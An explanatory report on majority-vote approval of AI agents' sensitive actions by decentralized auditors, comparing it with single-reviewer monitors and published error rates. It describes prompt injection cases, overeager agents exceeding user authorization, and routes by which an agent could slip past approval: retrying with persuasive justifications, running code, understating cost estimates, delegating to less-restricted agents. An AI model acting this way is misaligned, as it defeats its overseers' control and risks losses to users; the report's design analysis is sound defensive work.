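# Majority-vote approval of AI agent actions by a decentralized network of auditors

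## What the approval panel is and how a request passes through it

An approval panel is a group of independent reviewers who vote on whether an AI agent may carry out a sensitive action, such as paying a bill or deleting a folder. The action runs only if enough of them approve. In *TRUST*, a white paper from April 2026, Huang, Tan and colleagues proposed drawing the reviewers from an open network that no single company operates. The paper also covers several other uses of the network. It describes the approval vote in a few sentences and does not specify most of the details, including the size of the panel.

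### Agents, tool calls and sensitive actions

An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending payments, running code or writing e-mail. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins et al., 2024) adds that such a system acts independently, without a person directing each step.

Most current agents are built around a language model, which only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and gives its input values, such as `transfer_funds` with an account number and an amount. Separate software then reads the message and runs the function. An action can therefore be checked after the model writes the call and before the software runs it. Huang and colleagues propose small add-ons for LangChain and AutoGPT, two toolkits for building agents, that intercept a call and hold it until a decision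 comes back.

This only works if the agent has no other route to the tool. An agent that knows the company's bank password can log in and pay without a vote. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), a draft internet standard that lapsed in July 2026, addresses this by putting the interceptor in protected software that the agent cannot modify. The TRUST white paper has no equivalent for agents.

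Huang and colleagues give four risks as reasons to check an agent's actions beforehand instead of reviewing the logs afterwards. Some actions are hard to undo. An error in one agent can spread to others that depend on its output. An agent can drift towards subgoals its user never wanted. An attacker can hijack an agent, for instance by planting instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection). The first risk is the main reason to vote in advance, since a later review can catch the other three but cannot recover a deleted backup.

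A vote before every action would be far too slow, so the authors reserve it for four classes of call.

| Class | Calls that need approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Files | deleting files or directories, changing permissions, writing to system directories | clearing an old project folder that still holds the only copy of a contract |
| Money | transferring funds, authorizing payments, modifying accounts | paying a supplier |
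| Communication | e-mail to outside recipients, public posts, forms that create binding agreements | sending a price quote to a customer |
| System | running arbitrary code, installing packages, changing configuration | installing a software library from the internet |

The list identifies actions by the name of the call and sets no minimum amount, so a $5 payment needs a vote just as a $50,000 one does. Aylward's draft has a sample policy that approves payments up to $1,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a finance review board, which seems closer to what a company would want. Running code is harder to handle because a programming agent does little else. If every run needs a panel, the agent will spend much of its time waiting. But if the operator exempts code, the agent can use it to avoid the other approvals, since a few lines can delete a file or send an e-mail.

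### One request, step by step

Suppose a company tells an agent to pay this month's approved invoices. One of them is for $4,800 from a supplier the company knows. The agent asks to send $48,000 to a bank account the company has never paid.

Such a request could have several causes. The agent may have misread the amount. A fraudster posing as the supplier may have sent the agent new bank details. Or the supplier may really have changed banks, in which case only the amount is wrong. The request looks the same in each case, so the panel has to decide without knowing which one is true.

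In the flow that Huang and colleagues describe, the request goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes an action request with its intent, the parameters and a justification. Here the intent is to settle the supplier's invoice, the parameters are the new account and $48,000, and the justification might be that the supplier announced the account by e-mail.
2. The request goes to the network of auditors with an urgency level.
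3. Auditors judge three things: whether the action fits the stated goal, whether the parameters are reasonable, and whether the action breaks a policy. Paying this supplier does fit the goal. The amount is ten times the invoice, and many companies have a rule about first payments to a new account.
4. If a majority approves, the call runs and the money leaves. If not, control returns to the agent, which makes a new plan.
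5. The network writes the decision to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in copy, so that nobody can quietly alter an entry later.

The white paper does not define the urgency levels in step 2 or specify who sets them. Elsewhere it recommends three speeds for audits in general: under 2 seconds with programs only, under 30 seconds with programs and language models, and under 24 hours when people take part. If urgency levels map onto these speeds, a request marked as urgent never reaches a person. Payment fraud typically relies on urgency, so an agent that copies the tone of a fraudulent e-mail into its own request would steer the case away from human reviewers, who are best placed to check the request by phone.

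When the agent replans in step 4, it can correct the extra zero and submit a better request, or it can keep the $48,000 and write a more persuasive justification. Huang and colleagues set no limit on how often an agent may ask again. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel wrongly approves a request like this one 5% of the time, and that each attempt goes to a new panel whose errors are independent of earlier panels' errors. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A cap on retries, or a rule that later panels see earlier refusals, would be easy to add.

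The public record helps an investigator find out which auditors let the payment through, but it does not bring the money back. The paper does not specify how much of an action request goes on the ledger. For audits of reasoning, the ledger holds only votes, verdicts and digital fingerprints, and the content is kept encrypted elsewhere. A company would presumably insist on the same for its suppliers' bank details.

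### Who the auditors are

An auditor can be a program, a language model or a person. The white paper has different prices, speeds and tasks for each kind.

Programs apply fixed rules, take under a tenth of a second and cost $0.001 to $0.01 per check. In the invoice case, a program could compare the account number with the supplier file and the amount with the invoice. Language models take one to five seconds and cost $0.01 to $0.10 per check. They can read the e-mail about the new account and judge whether it makes sense as a reason to pay. People take minutes to hours and cost $1 to $10 per check, but they can call the supplier. Huang and colleagues send high-stakes agent decisions to human experts, so a payment of $48,000 would probably go to one of them. Huang and colleagues do not say whether one panel can mix the three kinds, or how a program's rejection would then be weighed against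 approvals from two language models.

In this proposal, "decentralized" means that anyone can join as an auditor and no single operator can choose the panel, overrule it or switch it off. Auditors join by depositing money, called a stake, which they can lose for bad votes. The protocol then picks auditors for each case at random, with better odds for larger stakes.

The openness has limits in practice, because someone has to verify the human experts' credentials. The white paper also describes the network of auditors as "permissionless" in one place and its blockchain as "permissioned" in another, meaning that only admitted parties may run it. Both could be true if auditor membership is open but a closed group keeps the ledger. But the authors also plan to deploy on Ethereum, a public blockchain that anyone may help run, so it is hard to tell which design they intend.

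### Why not one central reviewer?

The case against a single reviewer comes mostly from *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the first of the TRUST papers. It gives four reasons, all about checking the written reasoning of language models. First, one reviewer is a single point of failure that an attacker can target, and nobody corrects its biases. Second, one reviewer cannot keep up with the volume. Third, outsiders cannot verify what a private reviewer does. Fourth, whoever sees a model's complete reasoning could use it to copy the model.

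Not all of these reasons apply when the panel reviews actions instead of reasoning. The first and strongest does, because a planted instruction that fools one reviewer might not fool the other four if they differ enough. Outside verification is also still useful, since a supplier or an insurer may want proof that the agent's owner did not secretly approve its payments.

Volume is a weaker argument for using many auditors on action requests than on reasoning. A long chain of reasoning splits into pieces that auditors can check in parallel, but every panel member has to read all of a short action request, so a panel of five does five times the work of one reviewer. Privacy becomes an argument against the panel, because five strangers from an open network would see what one employee sees today. In the reasoning audits each auditor sees only a fragment, but for actions Huang and colleagues ask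 for a request with "full context", and it is difficult to see how an auditor could judge the $48,000 without the invoice.

A company can protect against one reviewer's mistake without an open network by having five different models review each action on its own servers. Aylward's draft proposes an intermediate design, in which regional authorities approve actions and high-risk approvals need the agreement of at least two regions. Compared with both, the open network adds protection against the operator, who might otherwise pressure the reviewers or replace them. This protection matters a lot to someone who distrusts the agent's owner, but much less to a company that mainly fears its own agent's errors.

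### Two kinds of error and two kinds of threshold

A panel can make two kinds of error, and which is worse depends on the action. It can approve a harmful or unauthorized action, such as the $48,000 payment (a false approval), or refuse a legitimate one (a false refusal). For example, suppose the agent corrects the amount to $4,800 and the supplier confirms the new account by phone. If the panel still refuses the payment, the supplier gets its money late and the company has paid for a review that made the outcome worse.

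The approval threshold is the number or share of approving votes that an action needs in order to run. The participation quorum is the number of votes that auditors must cast for a decision to count. For example, on a panel of seven with a participation quorum of five, there is no valid decision if three auditors approve, one refuses and three never answer, even though three quarters of the votes cast were in favour. Huang and colleagues use "quorum" for the approval threshold and set no participation quorum.

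They also give three different approval thresholds. They describe the agent vote as requiring a majority, but their general voting rule requires two thirds, weighted by stake. Their sample contract for agents (a program that runs on a blockchain) accepts a sensitive action once a list of approvers has two entries, without checking that the two differ or that either is an auditor. On a panel of five with equal stakes, these thresholds require three, four and two approvals respectively. Three approvals would release the $48,000 under the majority rule but not under the two-thirds rule.

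### Where the proposal stands

In the October 2025 paper, auditors check reasoning traces, the written steps by which a model reaches its answer, but do not approve actions. The design already includes the three kinds of auditor, the ledger and sealed votes, which auditors submit in scrambled form and open only after voting has closed. The April 2026 white paper, version 0.1, extends the network to model rankings, data labelling and the approval of agent actions.

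Huang and colleagues report one test with agents, on WebArena and AgentBench, two collections of multi-step computer tasks. The rate of harmful actions fell from 8.2% without their system to 0.4% with it. This is weak evidence for the panel itself, because the system also included continuous monitoring, automatic rollback and repair of failed steps, and they do not report the effect of the vote alone. They also do not say how many auditors there were or what kind.

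No public network appears to run such votes today. The closest equivalent on Ethereum is *ERC-8004*, a draft standard under which an agent asks one named validator to check its work and receives a score from 0 to 100. The standard has no voting rule. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the infrastructure vendor Alchemy, reports that the identity and reputation registries have been live since January 2026, but that the developers withdrew the validation registry for rework. A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum thread suggested that a "consortium of voters" could release a payment held in escrow, though that vote would come after the job. GenLayer, a blockchain project, is more similar because it connects each validator to a language model and settles questions by majority vote. However, its validators vote on the results of blockchain contracts and do not screen an agent's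 tool calls. GenLayer announced its Bradbury test network in January 2026 as a step towards a public launch, but as of early October 2026 there is no sign that the launch has happened.

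## How auditors judge goal, parameters and policy

Huang and colleagues name the auditors' three criteria in one sentence. They give no rubric, no list of evidence an auditor should see and no example of a request that should fail. Two careful auditors could disagree about the same payment just because they interpret "reasonable" differently.

Researchers who build single reviewers and rule engines have had to define their tests more exactly, and a panel could borrow much of its rubric from them. The invoice case, a request to send $48,000 to a new account for a $4,800 bill, is a good example for trying out each test.

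### Goal: does the action help with what the user asked?

To judge whether an action serves the user's goal, an auditor needs the user's own instruction, the exact call that will run and the steps that led up to it. Asking whether the action helps to carry out the instruction is a stronger test than asking whether it contradicts the instruction, because hardly any actions do. For example, someone who asks for a summary of an article rarely adds "and don't post it on social media", so posting it wouldn't contradict the instruction.

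Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a defence against planted instructions on the stronger form. A language model first collects every instruction the user has given. For each step the agent proposes, the model then estimates how much the step helps with each instruction, from 0 to 1, and the system adds up the estimates. If c(e, t) is the contribution of step e to user instruction t, the total is

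C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

If C(e) is zero, the system blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals. Intermediate steps count as contributions. When the user wants a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high even though it doesn't book one. When the user wants to share a budget, searching the recent files for it gets a medium score because it is a sensible attempt. But emailing Bob contributes nothing if the user asked to email Alice.

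AlignmentCheck is more lenient. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an experimental part of Meta's security toolkit for agents. Its prompt has the reviewing model flag only actions that are clearly unrelated to the user's request and have some effect. Actions that are related but not directly aligned pass, as do harmless ones such as waiting. In doubtful cases, the model should assume that nothing is wrong. One of the prompt's examples of a misaligned action is reading the user's private notes to summarize the news.

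Applied to the invoice task, the wording of the two rules would give roughly these verdicts:

| Proposed action | Must help (Task Shield) | Must not be clearly unrelated (AlignmentCheck) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's invoice | pass | pass |
| Pay next month's invoice as well | block: the user asked for this month's | pass: related to the task |
| Wait five minutes | block, unless waiting helps | pass: no effect |
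| E-mail the customer list to an outside address | block | block |

The early payment is the interesting case because money leaves the company without anyone having asked for it. AlignmentCheck runs after every agent action, so a strict rule would constantly interrupt the agent. A panel votes only on sensitive calls, so it can require that the action help achieve the goal.

Even the stricter rule is easy to pass as written, because any total above zero is enough. A generous score of 0.1 for "related to invoices" would let the early payment through. The system also adds scores across all instructions, so a long to-do list makes the test easier to pass. A panel would do better to require a clear link to one instruction and have the auditor name that instruction.

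### The user's goal and the agent's version of it

In the white paper, auditors compare the action with the "stated goal", but the paper doesn't specify who states it. The agent writes the action request, including the intent. If the auditors see only that request, they can check only whether the action matches the intent the agent wrote.

An example in the appendix of the LlamaFirewall paper shows how judging an action against the agent's own statement of the goal can go wrong. A user had asked an agent to order Halloween costumes and party goods. One of the agent's product searches returned a planted request, written as if by the user, to start over and list some saved apartments. The agent reasoned that the user had changed the request and went to fetch the apartments. That action fits the agent's new statement of the goal, but all six Llama models that compared it with the user's original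 request flagged it.

The auditor needs a reliable label of who wrote each piece of text. Trusting user messages and ignoring whatever tools return would fail in this example, because the real order had also reached the agent through a tool, a message inbox.

Users also deliberately let other sources supply part of the goal. Jia and colleagues describe a user who says "complete my to-do list", after which a tool returns two items, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. Those items are now the goal, although the user never typed them. Similarly, the user who gave the invoice instruction meant the agent to take the payees and amounts from the list of approved invoices, but not from the inbox. An e-mail that announces a new bank account may be true, but it has no authority to change the task.

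A program can check that the request quotes the user's instruction word for word and that the invoice number is on the approved list, but deciding whether a step helps requires judgement.

Some goals are too vague for the test to work. If the user says "look after our suppliers", almost any payment helps a little. The auditor can quickly check for this by trying to think of a plausible action that the goal would rule out. If nothing comes to mind, the verdict should be "cannot tell".

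One remedy is to write the goal down before the agent starts. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a short single-author preprint, proposes a structured file called an intent specification. It contains the objective with a measurable condition for success, the forbidden actions, the policy rules and the triggers for extra checks. For the invoice task, the objective might be to pay every approved invoice for the month once, in the invoiced amount, to the account in the supplier file. The specification might forbid changing that account and require an extra check for any payment above $10,000.

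Auditors can judge an action far more easily against such a file than against "pay this month's approved invoices". Few users will write one for a one-off errand, but for a monthly payment run they only have to do it once. If the agent drafts the file, the user has to read and confirm it. Otherwise, the auditors are again relying on the agent's own version of the user's instructions.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

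Suppose the agent pays the $4,800 invoice ten times. Each payment matches the invoice, goes to a supplier the company owes money, and looks helpful by itself, but the nine extra payments cost the company $43,200.

Both published checks are weak against this. Jia and colleagues score each instruction separately, although the model can consult the conversation so far. Chennabasappa and colleagues write that AlignmentCheck reasons over the agent's entire record of steps, but the prompt in their appendix has the model judge only the latest action and use the record as background. They also cut the record to a fixed length to save computation, so the model may not see the early steps of a long task.

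If an open network's protocol draws new auditors for each request, they will not know about earlier payments. The request therefore has to include those payments, or at least a running total and a record of which invoices have been paid.

Elsewhere in their design, Huang and colleagues break a task into a graph whose nodes are agent actions and whose links are dependencies and data flows. With that graph, an auditor could see that ten payments are linked to one invoice. It's unclear whether an approval request would include the graph.

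### Parameters: reasonable compared with what?

A payment is reasonable if it is close enough to some reference value, so an auditor who has no reference value can only guess. For example, $48,000 is ordinary for a delivery van but absurd for a box of printer paper.

The simplest check compares an action's parameters with a fixed range. *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) uses a contract on a blockchain that looks up the policy for the type of action and rejects any parameters outside its bounds. The paper tests this on simulated inventory orders, traffic signals and health alerts. Ranges catch large errors, such as an order for a million boxes, but they have to allow the largest legitimate case. If a company sometimes pays $60,000 for machinery, a range that allows this would also accept an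 improper payment of $48,000.

Past behaviour gives a narrower reference. Suppose the last twelve payments to this supplier averaged $4,700, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $300. The $48,000 request is then (48,000 − 4,700) / 300, or about 144, standard deviations above the average. A program that flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average would set the limit at $5,600. That would stop the $48,000 request but not a fraudulent one for $5,500. It would also flag a legitimate order for the whole year, and it wouldn't work for a new supplier with no payment history.

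The invoice is a better reference than either because it gives the exact amount for this payment. Even $5,500 is wrong by $700 when checked against the invoice. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal audit agent that compares invoices with purchase orders in this way.

A program can do the comparison, but deciding what a mismatch means takes judgement. Ten unpaid invoices of $4,800 would add up to $48,000, in which case the amount is right and the request is badly explained. The auditor has to look for the other nine invoices before calling the amount a mistake.

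The recipient is harder to check than the amount. A program can detect that the account is new, but neither it nor an auditor who only reads the request can tell whether the supplier changed banks. The e-mail with the new details is poor evidence, since a fraudster would send the same one. To confirm the change, someone has to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

Scope matters most for actions that don't involve money. An agent that should clear an old project folder may give a path one level too high and delete every project, and this call looks almost identical to the correct one. A program can work out what the path covers, count the files and report when someone last changed one, but a person who knows the projects should judge whether anybody still needs them. For an e-mail, the equivalent check is how many people will receive it and how many of them work outside the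 company.

How easily an action can be reversed affects how sure the auditor should be before approving it, but not whether its parameters are right. Deleting a folder is a minor risk if a recent backup exists, and a program can check for one. A payment scheduled for tomorrow leaves a day to cancel, while an instant transfer may be permanent.

All of these comparisons depend on a reference the agent can't change. Suppose the agent updates the supplier file on Monday because of the e-mail and requests the payment on Tuesday. The account now matches the file, so the recipient check passes. The update needed its own approval and was arguably the more dangerous action. Huang and colleagues list account modification as a sensitive call, though it's not clear that editing a supplier's details would count.

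### Policy: rules for programs and rules for readers

In the policy test, the auditor checks whether a rule forbids the action or requires something else to happen first. To do this, the auditor needs the rules in force and every fact they mention.

A program can apply a rule like "No single payment above $10,000 without a second signature" in a fraction of a second, but "Do not act on unusual payment instructions" requires interpretation. Many rules that look mechanical also depend on judgment. For example, a sample configuration in the policy algebra paper requires human approval for "destructive" actions, but a program can enforce this only for tools that someone has labelled as destructive. If nobody labelled the tool that runs code, the agent can delete files through it without approval. Tripathi and colleagues list missing labels of this kind among the ways their system can fail.

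Huang and colleagues also expect users and organizations to write policies as rules for a program. Their sample contract checks only the number of approvers and whether the task's estimated cost stays under a ceiling. Whoever calls the contract supplies the estimate, so an agent could enter a low figure to pass the cost check.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, is much more specific about how to apply a policy. The software reads the transaction that the agent wants signed and applies the policy to the values in it, regardless of what the agent declared. It then runs eight checks in a fixed order. If it can't read the transaction, it sends the request to a person.

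The same checks apply to bank payments with small changes. Suppose the company's policy for supplier payments allows up to $10,000 per payment and $30,000 per day, only during office hours and only to accounts in the supplier file. The agent has already spent $12,000 today, and the company has $200,000 in the bank.

| Check | Limit in the example | The $48,000 request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount per payment | $10,000 | fail |
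| 2. Time window | 08:00 to 18:00 | pass, at 10:15 |
| 3. Permitted recipients | accounts in the supplier file | fail |
| 4. Permitted networks (blockchains in the original) | domestic bank transfer | pass |
| 5. Permitted methods | ordinary transfer | pass |
| 6. Review of first payment | required | pass, the agent has paid under this policy before |
| 7. Minimum balance afterwards | $50,000 | pass, $152,000 would remain |
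| 8. Daily, weekly and monthly budgets | $30,000 per day | fail, the total would be $60,000 |

Check 6 concerns the agent's first successful payment under a policy, not its first payment to a given recipient. Once the agent has paid one supplier, a payment to a stranger's account also passes the check, and only the list of permitted recipients can block it.

The budget check comes last because the software reserves the money in the same step that a payment passes, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same remaining budget. The running total also limits the repeated-invoice problem. With $18,000 left for the day, only three more payments of $4,800 would fit.

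Wang's algorithm abandons a policy at the first failed check, so on this request it would find the excessive amount but not the unknown recipient. That is enough for an automatic decision, but for a panel it would be more useful to run all eight checks and attach the results, since an agent told only about the amount will fix that and resubmit the request.

### When policies conflict or are silent

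In AESP, an agent can have several policies at once. If a payment passes all eight checks under any one of them, the software approves it automatically. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

Wang argues, reasonably, that this lets a company set a separate limit for each supplier, or keep an emergency policy with higher limits alongside the everyday one. But suppose the emergency policy allows payments of up to $60,000 to anyone. The $48,000 request would fail under the supplier policy but pass under the emergency policy, and the payment would go out automatically. None of the eight checks covers what a payment is for, so the software cannot detect that there is no emergency. Wang accepts that the most permissive matching policy decides the outcome, and makes the owner responsible for not writing overly broad policies. The owner must confirm any change that loosens a policy, and some changes, such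 as a higher budget, require a fingerprint or face scan.

The policy algebra from Tripathi and colleagues does the opposite. When two policies apply, it keeps the smaller budget, only the tools and data that both allow, and every approval or evidence requirement from either. They prove that adding a policy can never widen what an agent may do. Under this rule the $48,000 payment fails because the everyday limit still applies. But that limit would also apply in a real emergency, which makes the emergency policy pointless.

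A sensible compromise would be to treat permissions as alternatives, as Wang does, but add a few prohibitions that no permission can override. "Never pay an unconfirmed account" should be one of these prohibitions, while the supplier limit and the emergency limit can stay alternatives.

The two systems also differ in what a person may approve. In AESP, a reviewer can release a payment that no policy permits. In the algebra, human approval is an additional condition, so it can't authorize a call that the agent had no right to make. A panel needs to know whether it can make exceptions, because that determines whether a broken rule is a reason for caution or requires rejection.

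Delegation creates another way around a rule. Say the invoice agent needs approval for payments to new accounts, but it can pass the job to a payment agent whose own policy has no such requirement. Tripathi and colleagues close this gap with a simple piece of logic. Each agent along the chain has a value h, which is 1 if its policy requires approval for the action and 0 if not. The chain as a whole requires approval if any agent in it does:

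h(chain) = h₁ or h₂ or … or hₙ

Here, 1 or 0 gives 1, so the payment has to wait for approval no matter which agent makes the final call. The result concerns approval by a human, but a requirement for a panel vote could pass down the chain in the same way. This only works if the software records the whole chain. If the invoice agent sends the payment agent an ordinary e-mail, the software may treat the message as a new request with no history.

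More generally, the algebra's guarantees are only as good as the facts that go into it. Tripathi and colleagues express this as a bound:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

A perfect rule engine makes the last term zero. If the system has the facts wrong in 3% of cases, for example because it doesn't recognize an account as new, up to 3% of actions could still be unsafe and get through. This limit also assumes that the written policy covers everything the company cares about, and Tripathi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

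Most policies have gaps, so it matters how a test treats actions that no rule mentions. Huang and colleagues have auditors look for violations, so such an action passes. Wang's AESP software looks for permission, so it refers an action outside every policy to a person. For sensitive actions, Wang's approach seems clearly safer. But AESP has gaps too. A policy with no limit for a given currency blocks payments in that currency, but one with an empty list of permitted recipients lets the agent pay anyone.

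### What a ballot could look like

Huang and colleagues describe only a vote for or against. A fuller ballot would list the evidence the auditor saw, a verdict on each criterion and a short reason. The reason is worth the extra effort because an auditor can be right by accident. In the apartment example, the smallest of the six Llama models flagged the agent, like the other five, but it objected to a legitimate product search and never mentioned the apartments.

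The ballot should also allow "cannot tell". Without it, an auditor who lacks evidence has to guess, or refuse without saying what was missing. An auditor who votes "cannot tell" should have to name the evidence that would settle the question, so that the vote doesn't become an easy way to avoid deciding. When the refused request goes back to the agent for replanning, the agent can then fetch the missing document or ask the user to make a phone call. Gupta's design has the system ask the agent to explain a suspicious action and keeps a signed record of the answer. The explanation can clear up a badly worded request, but it can't confirm a bank account because it comes from the agent.

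Here is such a ballot for the invoice case. The right-hand column covers a second attempt, in which the agent has corrected the amount but nobody has called the supplier. The company's rules require a second signature above $10,000 and a phone call before the first payment to a new account. The white paper doesn't specify how to combine the three verdicts into one vote, but each attempt breaks a rule, so refusal is the obvious choice.

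| | First request: $48,000 | Second request: $4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | user's instruction, approved invoices, supplier file, payment history, supplier's e-mail, payment rules | the same, plus the refusal of the first request |
| Evidence missing | second signature; confirmation of the account from outside the e-mail | confirmation of the account from outside the e-mail |
| Goal | Cannot tell. The user wants this supplier paid, but the account may not be the supplier's. | Cannot tell, for the same reason. |
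| Parameters: amount | Fail. It is ten times the invoice, and there are no other unpaid invoices. | Pass. It matches the invoice, which is still unpaid. |
| Parameters: recipient | Cannot tell. The account is not in the supplier file. | Cannot tell, for the same reason. |
| Reversibility | Low. The bank may not get the money back. | Low, with less at stake. |
| Policy | Fail. There is no second signature and no phone call. | Fail. There is no phone call. |
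| Vote | Refuse | Refuse |
| What would change the vote | the correct amount and a record of a call to the number on file | a record of a call to the number on file |

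## How accurately reviewers judge agent actions, and at what cost

Reviewers can vote incorrectly even when the criteria are clear. To measure how often they do, researchers have to give them actions whose correct verdict is already known. No one appears to have published such a test for a panel that votes on agent actions. One test covers the whole TRUST system, and several companies and research groups have tested single reviewers.

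### The test of the whole TRUST system

The WebArena and AgentBench test by Huang and colleagues measured more than harmful actions:

| | Without TRUST | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Harmful actions | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Recovery from failure | 12.1% | 73.4% |
| Average added delay | – | 340 ms |
| Added cost | – | 8.3% |

Harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, a large drop, but Huang and colleagues don't define a harmful action. WebArena and AgentBench score whether an agent completes its task, so the researchers must have added their own test for harm. They also don't report the sample size, so 0.4% could mean one harmful action in 250 or four in 1,000. With one in 250, the 95% confidence interval would reach up to about 2.2%, still well below 8.2%.

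It is harder to tell whether the panel was necessary, because they tested it together with automatic repairs and didn't try a single reviewer in its place. They also don't report how many legitimate actions the system refused. The higher success rate doesn't show that wrong refusals were rare, because an agent that gets a second attempt can still finish its task after one. They attribute the higher rate to self-healing, in which the system removes a failed step, keeps the valid work and tries again.

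### What 340 milliseconds leaves room for

Elsewhere in the white paper, an audit by programs and language models takes 7.5 seconds: 2.1 to build a graph of the material, 0.3 to pick auditors, 1.5 to send them the content, 3.0 for the models to judge it, and 0.6 to count the votes and finalize the result. An audit that includes people takes 60 to 300 seconds. Even a single language model takes about 5.2 seconds in the paper's comparison, 15 times the 340 milliseconds reported for agents.

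These figures are compatible if the 340 milliseconds are an average over all actions and most actions skip the panel. If s is the share of actions that go to a vote and each vote takes 7.5 seconds, then

s = 0.34 / 7.5 ≈ 4.5%

or about one action in 22. If every vote included a person, the share would be at most 0.34 / 60, or about one action in 176. Huang and colleagues don't report the share, or whether they averaged over actions or over tasks.

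The 4.5% share also seems too small to explain the safety result. Harmful actions fell by 7.8 percentage points, but a panel that sees 4.5% of actions can block at most 4.5% of them. Either something else prevented the rest, or most votes were much faster. With only programs voting, at two seconds per vote, the panel could have seen 17% of actions. An early refusal may also have kept an agent from taking several harmful steps later.

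The cost figure has a similar problem. The table extends the white paper's prices to five votes and adds the error rates that Huang and colleagues use in their calculations:

| Auditor | Error rate | Price per vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0% | $0.001–0.01 | $0.005–0.05 |
| Language model | about 5% | $0.01–0.10 | $0.05–0.50 |
| Person | about 30% | $1–10 | $5–50 |

A task must cost between $0.60 and $6 for one vote by five language models to add only 8.3% to its cost, and between $60 and $600 for one vote by five people. These are rough estimates at best, because the same paper also lists different prices: $0.01 to $0.05 for programs and $0.50 to $2.00 for human review.

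The error rates are for checking steps of reasoning, and they don't distinguish false approvals from false refusals. Oddly, human reviewers get the high-stakes decisions but have by far the highest error rate. The paper proposes using several experts, so the accuracy of those decisions depends heavily on how the experts' votes are combined.

### Reviewers in coding agents and browsers

Companies that sell coding agents have published the share of harmful actions wrongly approved and the share of legitimate actions wrongly refused.

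Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no review. For riskier actions, such as shell commands, a language model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model reviews the action again with written reasoning and makes the final decision. Unlike TRUST, auto mode limits retries. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

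The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. When Anthropic also showed it the explanations and output, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user had authorized. The justification in a TRUST action request could mislead auditors in the same way.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in an isolated sandbox where it can do little damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of typical use, 720 of 10,000 actions need review and the reviewer refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives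 the planned action and recent context, and may approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it.

Google's Chrome browser has a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that can veto an agent's action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Parker publishes no error rates for the critic.

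Two later tests of Claude Code's auto mode gave very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test with 128 scenarios about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files. In the stress test, Claude Opus judged which of the agent's actions were harmful, and people checked its labels.

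| Reviewer | Test set | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | – | 0.4% |
| | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | the same 1,053 commands | 86.4% | – |
| Auto mode (BestHub) | 253 actions in the stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |
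| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | real requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% refused, rightly or wrongly |
| | synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| | synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | – |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to overwriting the branch's history. In the invoice case, a reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "pay this month's approved invoices" as consent to pay a new account.

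The stress test's 81% has two causes. BestHub reports that 160 of the 253 actions reached the reviewing model, which approved 70.3% of the harmful ones it reviewed. By these figures, the model approved 64 harmful actions, and another 51 never reached it because auto mode treats their type of action as safe. A panel would also miss harmful calls that aren't on its list of sensitive actions. The 64 approvals are harder to explain, but the scenarios deliberately varied how precisely the user named the target, so they probably contained more ambiguous instructions than ordinary work does.

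The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which counts against a scheme that sends its hardest cases to people. However, they were working on an unfamiliar test project, and approving commands was a side task. An expert who has a deposit at risk and reads one request at a time might do much better, but this has not been tested.

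More context can help a reviewer catch dangerous actions. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

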